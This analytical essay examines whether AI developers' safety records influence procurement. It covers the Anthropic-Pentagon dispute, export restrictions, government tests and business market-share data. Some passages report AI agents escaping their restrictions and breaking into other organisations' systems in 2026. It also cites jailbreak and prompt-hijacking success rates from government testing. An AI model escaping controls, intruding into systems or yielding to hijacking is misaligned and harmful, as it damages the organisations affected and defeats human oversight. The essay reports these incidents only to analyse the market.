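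The government opposed a rehearing on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not announced a decision by late November. A legal analyst expects it to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

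### How the label reaches private buyers

Suppose our bank also provides payment services to military bases. Under Hegseth's original announcement, it would have had to give up either that work or Claude. Government lawyers later told the court that contractors could use Claude for other customers, and could even write military software with it under a general licence, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But these assurances concerned the designation that Lin later struck down. Under the surviving designation, the Pentagon can bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The ruling does not cover civilian agencies or the contractors' other work.

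The bank would therefore have to keep Claude out of its military work and be able to prove it. That may be hard if the same software team serves every customer, or if a supplier has built Claude into a product. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned that contractors and subcontractors relying on Anthropic's models now risk legal trouble and disruption. A cautious bank might decide that using another model everywhere is simpler than separating its military work from the rest.

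Some buyers reacted before any court had ruled. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about associating with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons. This evidence came from Anthropic, which had a reason to stress the damage, but Lin treated it as undisputed.

Anthropic said in its prospectus that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of its revenue, but that the government's attitude could hurt its relations with commercial customers. According to Nolan, the company warned that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand stronger contractual protection.

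Those indirect losses could be much larger than the direct ones, so even a developer with very few government contracts could lose a lot from a government's disapproval. Suppose that out of every $100 a developer earns, $1 comes from government agencies and $20 (an invented figure) comes from companies that also do defence work. Anthropic said in court that it feared the full set of restrictions would cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. At those rates, the developer would lose $10 to $20 from these companies, which is 10 to 20 times what it would lose if every agency left.

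The Pentagon also had trouble leaving Anthropic. According to Freedom Bunker, it used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had failed. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September officials expected to have moved all classified AI work by October, more than seven months after Trump's order. A bank preparing for such an order should probably assume that a full move will take months.

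### The June export restrictions

In March 2026 the US government objected that Anthropic restricted its models too much. In June it intervened for nearly the opposite reason. After officials learned of a way around some of Fable's safeguards, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, which led the company to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

The Pentagon wanted fewer refusals, while the officials behind the June order wanted refusals harder to get around. The two complaints are compatible, because a government can want a model that obeys its own soldiers and refuses everyone else. But a developer would struggle to please both sets of officials by becoming "safer" in general.

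Safety concerns led to the June order, but it applied to people according to their nationality. Under its terms, a German bank's security team would have lost the tool it used to find flaws in its own systems, even though an American criminal could have kept access.

### Tests, bans and investigations

No major government publishes a ranking of AI developers by safety, but public bodies compare them in other ways. The bank can use the results if it knows what each body is trying to find out.

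CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has come closest to a direct comparison. In *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), it tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against four from OpenAI and Anthropic. Assistants built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. When testers used a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of openly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The first result is very relevant to the bank because its assistant will read emails from strangers.

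CAISI measured security, but it chose which models to compare by their developers' nationality. It also scored how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. The results show that particular models were easy to hijack, and an American developer could release one that was just as weak. They don't support Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's general conclusion that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

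Several governments, including those of Australia, Taiwan and Texas, had already banned DeepSeek from official devices. Officials mainly feared that the app would send data to China, so the bans are about data security and nationality. A bank that ran DeepSeek's published weights on its own servers would avoid most of that risk, but the model would still be easy to hijack.

The UK AI Security Institute focuses on frontier safety more than any of the others. It tests American models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and it documented the unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and other models. It can compare only models it has been able to test, and it does not tell companies which to buy. The British government is also courting AI companies, so the institute has some reason to stay on good terms with the developers whose models it tests.

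The European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce those demands with fines. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself. The Act applies to every developer that sells in the EU, whatever its nationality, so safety and legal compliance drive these requests. Confidentiality rules cover much of what the Commission receives, so the bank would usually learn only of a formal decision. A request alone doesn't show that a developer did anything wrong, because the Commission can send one without suspecting a violation.

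Reuters reported on September 30, 2026, that an official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios described it as an inquiry into AI safety. The FTC enforces the law against deceptive business practices, so it could compare what developers say about safety with what they do. But the FTC is part of the same federal government that Lin found had retaliated against Anthropic, so a buyer should wait for published evidence before counting the inquiry against any developer.

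Financial supervisors ask what would happen to the financial system if a supplier failed. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, they designate technology suppliers as critical based on how many financial firms depend on them and how hard they would be to replace. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. If a bank rents Claude through Amazon, European supervisors can therefore inspect Amazon's cloud business but not Anthropic. Because the main concern is continuity, a developer could be designated or left off the list regardless of how careful it is about safety. Britain has a similar scheme.

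### Rules for public purchases

The Pentagon requires AI suppliers to accept any lawful use. US civilian agencies follow memos from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) covers control of government data, the difficulty of switching suppliers and a preference for American AI. A second memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025), requires language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and requires agencies to obtain documents such as acceptable-use policies and system cards. An agency could find a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities in a system card, but neither memo calls for agencies to evaluate those tests. A Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, mentioned in The Vanguard USA, would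 come closer to addressing frontier safety.

In the EU, public buyers follow the general procurement directive of 2014 and can use official model contract clauses for buying AI, which cover matters such as data quality, human oversight and transparency. Once the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, many public bodies will also have to assess how such a system affects people's fundamental rights. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including large-scale harm, but they owe that duty to regulators, and buyers don't have to score bidders on it.

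Britain's Procurement Act 2023 lets ministers exclude suppliers that threaten national security. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) advises officials on using AI securely and keeping people in control, but neither document covers how a developer would prevent a catastrophe.

A European or British official who wanted to add that question would face a legal obstacle. In both systems, the criteria for choosing a winner must relate to the subject of the contract, and the EU directive rules out judging a bidder's general corporate policy. A French ministry could ask a bidder to report any escape by the model it supplies, because that concerns the service the ministry is buying. It probably could not deduct points from a bidder for dropping a pledge to pause training.

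## Whether safety posture changes what companies buy

Unlike a French ministry, a private company can turn down a careless developer for any reason. Whether companies do so is a matter of revealed preference, meaning what their purchases, rather than their survey answers, show they value. The people choosing our bank's assistant might sincerely tell a pollster that safety comes first and then sign with the developer that has the best coding tool.

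### What buyers tell surveys

In 2024 Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, reported why companies had moved to a new language model (quoted in Willison, 2024). The most common reason was "security and safety considerations" (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). The figures add up to 173%, so respondents could give several reasons, and the results don't show which one was decisive.

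The wording is a bigger problem than the narrow margins, because a manager afraid of leaked customer records would pick the same answer as one afraid of an engineered pandemic. The share of respondents who had frontier safety in mind could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 46%. It was probably near the low end, since buyers' own questionnaires rarely mention catastrophe.

Menlo's own explanation for the switching was performance. Anthropic's share of the enterprise market doubled from 12% to 24% that year as some companies left GPT-4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet "when the new model became state-of-the-art". Both accounts could be true of the same company. Its security team might have required certain protections, and its engineers might then have picked the best model that had them.

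### Four measures of the market

Investors have published very different figures for AI developers' market share. In December 2025, Menlo put Anthropic's share of companies' spending on language models at 40% and OpenAI's at 27%. VentureBeat based an argument about safety on those numbers without describing Menlo's sample or mentioning that Menlo has a stake in Anthropic.

A month later, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, gave OpenAI about 56%. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and disclosed that it has invested in OpenAI. They surveyed 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. An outside firm chose the executives non-randomly from its own database, and their companies may be further ahead with AI than most.

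Each investor found that the company it had backed was in the lead, though neither necessarily cheated. Wang and colleagues left out AI coding startups, which spend heavily on Claude. But the two figures are compatible only if large companies account for less than about 48% of all spending on models. Above that share, the 56% of their spending that goes to OpenAI would alone exceed OpenAI's 27% of the total.

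Payment records don't depend on what executives remember or want to say. Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and pays bills, tracks which of more than 70,000 US businesses pay each developer. Its economist Ara Kharazian (2026) reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 44.8% paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Ramp has a stake too, because at least eight of its investors also backed Anthropic's funding round in February, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026). But when Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April, Kharazian published a list of reasons to be pessimistic about Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

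Okta, which sells software for signing in to workplace applications, counted the accounts of more than 20,000 organisations up to June 2026. In that count, Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business accounts in March and in monthly users in April. Okta benefits if companies use many AI products, since each one needs a login.

| Measure | Reading | What it counts | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, December 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% | Spending on models | Invested in Anthropic |
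| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | OpenAI about 56% | Spending, as reported by 100 executives | Employer invested in OpenAI |
| Kharazian, October 2026 | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6% | US businesses that pay each developer | Ramp shares investors with Anthropic |
| Okta, June 2026 | Anthropic ahead of OpenAI | Business accounts and users | Sells sign-in software |

The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* pointed out that Ramp's index counts a company with one Claude subscription the same as one that spends millions. Okta leaves out models that companies rent through cloud providers, and Ramp would presumably record those purchases as payments to Amazon or Google. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through those two, so the omission is large.

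Most of Anthropic's customers in Ramp's data also paid OpenAI in October, so buying Claude is weak evidence of what they think of OpenAI's safety record. That month, 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for any AI, but the shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%. At least 28.6% of businesses must therefore have paid both, which is at least 64% of Anthropic's customers.

### The case that safety sells

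VentureBeat argued that Anthropic won business customers because its safety work made Claude more predictable. A company with thousands of employees using the same AI workflows suffers when a new model behaves differently from the old one. Anthropic monitors millions of patterns inside its models, including some linked to deception and flattery, and VentureBeat claimed this monitoring also catches erratic behaviour. By contrast, in April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update within days because it made ChatGPT flatter users too much.

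Some of the safety work matters to a bank. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports how often attackers succeeded when given up to 200 attempts, whereas OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reports results for single attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 200 times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A criminal can send the bank's assistant any number of emails, so the security team needs the results for repeated attempts.

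VentureBeat also quoted two customers. Gunjan Patel of Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company that gave Claude to 2,500 developers, said Anthropic "prioritized safety and security a lot more" than its competitors and discussed security in every meeting. The software company GitLab praised Claude for limiting "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors". Regulated buyers may have an extra reason to pay for safety, because they must justify their choices to regulators. A bank, for example, can use a 153-page system card to answer questions that a 60-page one doesn't cover.

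Buyers' reluctance to use the cheapest models also gives the argument some support. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that only 3.6% of Ramp's businesses used platforms that provide access to open-source models in August. That figure overstates open-source use because the platforms also sell closed models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that Chinese models have not visibly hurt OpenAI or Anthropic, although many businesses are sensitive to price. Companies are evidently paying for something the cheap models lack, which could be safety but could also be quality or distance from the Chinese government.

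Nearly all of this evidence concerns product safety. Patel, who works at a security company, talked about security. VentureBeat's main source, Simon Smith of the marketing agency Klick Health, preferred Claude for business documents because he liked its writing, though he thought OpenAI's best models were probably the smartest available. Nothing these customers said suggests that they would refuse a reckless developer that offered the same reliability for less.

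*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the market rewards only visible safety. In October 2024 SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates safety frameworks, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 because the company had replaced measurable thresholds with vaguer ones. A year later it cut the score to 1.7. Anthropic's valuation kept climbing, and the essay concludes that the market ignored the downgrade. That conclusion is too strong, because the company's rapid revenue growth could have hidden a modest loss of customers. But the essay is right that a worse score doesn't directly affect a buyer the way a model leaking customer files does.

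### Coding, price and distribution

The main rival explanation is that Claude was better at writing software. According to Menlo, Anthropic had 54% of the AI coding market in late 2025 and OpenAI had 21%, a much wider gap than in the market as a whole. The executives surveyed by Wang and colleagues attributed Anthropic's lead in software development and data analysis to its rapid improvement since late 2024. Three quarters of Anthropic's customers were using one of its two most advanced models, Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5. Only 46% of OpenAI's customers were using GPT-5.2 or its Pro version, and some kept older models because those worked well enough.

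Anthropic led in coding and OpenAI led in customer support, which fits the coding explanation better than the safety one. If buyers were paying for safe behaviour, Anthropic should have had a large lead in customer support, where a badly behaved assistant embarrasses the company publicly. But OpenAI got into customer support first, which could also explain its lead there.

Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, according to Kharazian. One per cent of Ramp's business customers account for 80% of what its customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of that 1% are venture-backed startups in technology, finance and technical services. Even if the other 99% all moved to the developer they considered safest, at most a fifth of that spending would move with them. Two unnamed customers brought in nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025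 revenue, according to Freedom Bunker, which believes they are the companies behind the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

xAI's growth is hard to explain by safety. The Future of Life Institute gave the company an F in July, yet the share of Ramp's businesses that pay it rose by 2.2 points in October to 6.3%. That was twice Anthropic's gain in the same month. Kharazian, who calls the company SpaceXAI, credits its coding tool, a popular agent and plentiful computing power. The purchases may be small, and companies may be trying Grok alongside other models. Still, a failing grade did not stop them from trying it.

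Price does little to explain Anthropic's rise. OpenAI's coding tool Codex did the same tasks for less money, and switching to it cost almost nothing, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. Companies that chose Claude anyway paid more, and their reason could have been better code, safer behaviour or their engineers' familiarity with it.

Distribution might account for the last of these. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that people who use Claude on their own "become advocates within their organizations", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. An employee who already likes Claude may matter more than the purchasing team's ranking. But many more people use ChatGPT at home, so this route should have helped OpenAI more. Distribution explains Microsoft's position much better. Wang and colleagues found that 65% of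 the executives they surveyed preferred established suppliers where they had the choice, and Anthropic had less than half as many accounts as Microsoft 365 in Okta's records.

Coding therefore explains Anthropic's gains better than safety does. Safety could still have mattered as a minimum standard, if buyers ruled out some developers before comparing how well the models code.

### After the Pentagon dispute

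Comparing purchases before and after a public event gives better evidence than comparing market shares, if little else changed at the same time. Economists call such an event a natural experiment. A rough one occurred in late February 2026, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI accepted a deal within hours, events that the industry followed widely.

Ramp changed its method in June, as it explained in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, so the two halves of the table below are not comparable. The change added almost five percentage points to OpenAI's share for October 2025. The old-method shares for that month come from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, and the new-method shares come from Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026).

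| Month | Method | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Old | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| December 2025 | Old | 16.7% | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | Old | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| March 2026 | Old | About 30.6% | About 35.2% |
| April 2026 | Old | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| October 2025 | New | 16.6% | 40.6% |
| August 2026 | New | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| September 2026 | New | 43.8% | 40.6% |
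| October 2026 | New | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The March figures in the table are calculated from the April shares Axios gave and its report that Anthropic's had risen 3.8% and OpenAI's had fallen 2.9%. The calculation assumes these changes are in percentage points. If Axios meant relative changes, Anthropic was already above 33% in March.

At first glance, businesses appear to have rewarded the refusal. Anthropic's share rose about 11 points in the two months after January, compared with about 5 in the three months before. OpenAI's share slipped in the same two months, then fell almost three points in April.

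But Anthropic's growth had begun to accelerate before Dario Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26. The company gained about 1.2 points a month between October and December, then 2.8 in January, according to *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian, 2026). Its share had been below 1% in mid-2023, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*. Products that are catching on often grow this way without help from the news. And because the readings are monthly, nobody can tell how much of February's gain came in the last two days of the month.

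Engineering teams, the market where Claude was strongest, were also buying much more AI at the time. Kharazian later described their spending in early 2026 as "hypergrowth". Publicity is another possible cause, since weeks of headlines about Claude would have led some people to try it whatever they thought of autonomous weapons.

Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge the same week, so a company that cared about catastrophic risk could have approved of its refusal but not its new policy. Other buyers had doubts about being associated with the dispute at all.

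The events of February therefore show only that Anthropic did not, on balance, lose a large share of its ordinary US customers by standing up to the government. It is unclear whether Anthropic won any. If OpenAI lost customers over its own deal, the loss didn't last, since its share in October 2026 was the same as a year earlier.

### After the July attacks

July 2026 should have been a better test because OpenAI's models had broken into other companies' systems, a clear failure of frontier safety. If business customers punish such failures, OpenAI should have lost ground in August.

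The share of businesses paying OpenAI rose by 0.09 points in August, while the share paying Anthropic rose by 0.34. The difference of a quarter of a point amounts to about 175 of Ramp's 70,000 companies and is smaller than Ramp's revisions to its own figures. Ramp first reported OpenAI's August share as 39.8%, but according to its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, the share rose by 1.12 points to 40.6% in September, which implies an August share of about 39.5%.

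September's results are harder to reconcile with the view that buyers punish unsafe developers. OpenAI paused training again after another agent escaped its restrictions, yet it gained more than four times as much as Anthropic. It had also just released Astra. Anthropic's token spending on Ramp (what customers pay for metered use) fell 13% that month, according to Freedom Bunker.

OpenAI's own figures are also hard to reconcile with a customer revolt over Hugging Face. It said its annualised revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter and the business part doubled, according to Freedom Bunker, citing the Financial Times. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose by 45% on the previous quarter to $16.8 billion, according to thezvi. The two companies' measures differ, and OpenAI had good reason to choose a flattering one because it was trying to raise $20 billion from investors, but even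 much slower growth would be evidence against a revolt.

Anthropic is a poor comparison group for this test because it disclosed on July 30 that its own models had broken into three organisations. A buyer who wanted to avoid models that escape could not do so by switching to Claude. A developer with no reported incidents would be a better comparison, but it may only have looked less carefully.

Buyers do not seem to have cut back on AI in general out of fear. Spending on tokens jumped by 42% in July and then grew by just 1.5% across August and September, but falling prices explain this stall much better. The average price per token had fallen by 41% from its peak in March, and companies used more tokens in those two months, when frightened buyers would have used fewer. Some US banks slowed their adoption of the newest models after the attack, which might have contributed to the stall.

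Kharazian also considered whether engineers' summer holidays had caused the weak August figures. He rejected that explanation a month later, again because token volume had risen. Many companies had made cheaper models the default for their staff.

Contracts did not prevent the customers who stayed from leaving. Businesses that had signed or seen such deals told Kharazian that customers had more bargaining power and that the terms were not very restrictive. Engineering costs are a more plausible obstacle, though sources disagree about them. Ramp calls switching cheap, while Wang and colleagues think it is getting more expensive. In the October VentureBeat survey, most companies that had replaced a model needed weeks of extra work. All three are probably right about different products, since a programmer can quickly switch coding tools but the bank would have to test its assistant again.

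### What safety policies cost in sales

Buyers have objected to some safety measures more clearly than they have favoured any. Anthropic predicted that its 30-day data-retention rule would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", according to Metz. OpenAI did not adopt a similar rule, so a bank that objected to Anthropic's could buy from OpenAI instead.

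According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus also discussed the data-retention problem, which he considers one reason the company struggled in the third quarter. He also notes that people disliked three of its recent Opus models, that Astra was impressive, and that demand is possibly weaker in summer. Ramp independently noted the "mediocre adoption of Fable 5". The government's recall had also interrupted access to Fable, and cheaper models were good enough for many tasks. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how many sales it lost because of the retention rule, but the amount could be large, since 1% of that quarter's revenue is $168 million.

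The replacement system should cost customers little. Its scans last 15 minutes at a time, and Anthropic expects the storage fees to be "immaterial", according to Metz. But the company had to build a new product to achieve this.

Restricting access also loses sales to the companies turned away, but it can make a product more desirable. Anthropic offers its Mythos model by invitation through a programme called Project Glasswing, which had about 200 vetted organisations in June. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, published that month, claims that the restriction became a selling point. That is plausible for a model that finds security flaws, since a bank would want to have it before criminals do.

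A developer that refuses one customer's terms can lose other customers too. Anthropic warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon might have this effect, according to Nolan, but a prospectus lists possible risks, so the warning is not evidence of lost sales. Anthropic also warned that too little safety could be expensive, because if it discovers a dangerous ability only after release, it may have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic.

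### A study that would settle the question

Market data can't separate the effect of safety on purchases from the effect of capability while the same developers lead on both. A choice experiment can separate them by using fictional suppliers. Researchers would show purchasing managers pairs of these suppliers and ask which one they would pick. Each supplier's price, performance, product safety and frontier safety would be set at random, so a supplier with a poor record on escaped models would be as likely as any other to have a model that writes excellent code.

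From enough choices, the researchers could estimate how much each feature adds to a supplier's appeal:

appeal = *a* × performance + *b* × product safety + *c* × frontier safety − *d* × price.

Buyers would pay *c* / *d* for one more grade of frontier safety. Suppose a higher grade adds 0.3 to a supplier's appeal and every extra $100,000 a year subtracts 0.1. Buyers would then pay $300,000 a year for the better grade, which is not enough to choose the careful developer imagined at the start, which cost the bank $500,000 more than its rivals. If *c* is close to zero and *b* is large, the 46% in Menlo's survey were almost certainly talking about security.

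Managers spend imaginary money more freely than their own budgets, so researchers would also need to track real purchases. A software marketplace that sells models from several developers could randomly assign its business customers to three groups, which would see each developer's frontier-safety grade, its product-safety grade, or no grade beside the price. Researchers would then record what each company bought over the following year. If the frontier grades changed purchases as much as the product grades did, that would show that buyers care about more than their own data.

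If 40% of companies normally choose the safest developer, the experiment would need about 1,500 companies in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 45%. The concentration of spending is a harder problem. Among 4,500 companies, the 45 that spend the most (the top 1%) might account for most of the money, so an experiment could show how ordinary companies choose without showing where most of the revenue goes.

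For the largest buyers, researchers would have to study decisions one at a time. They could ask each purchasing team to rank the developers and record its reasons before price negotiations start, then compare that record with the signed contract. If a team ranked one developer first for safety but bought from another, the researchers could use the price difference that changed its mind to estimate how much it valued its preference. The companies would have to open confidential files to outsiders, and the researchers should take no money from any developer or its investors.
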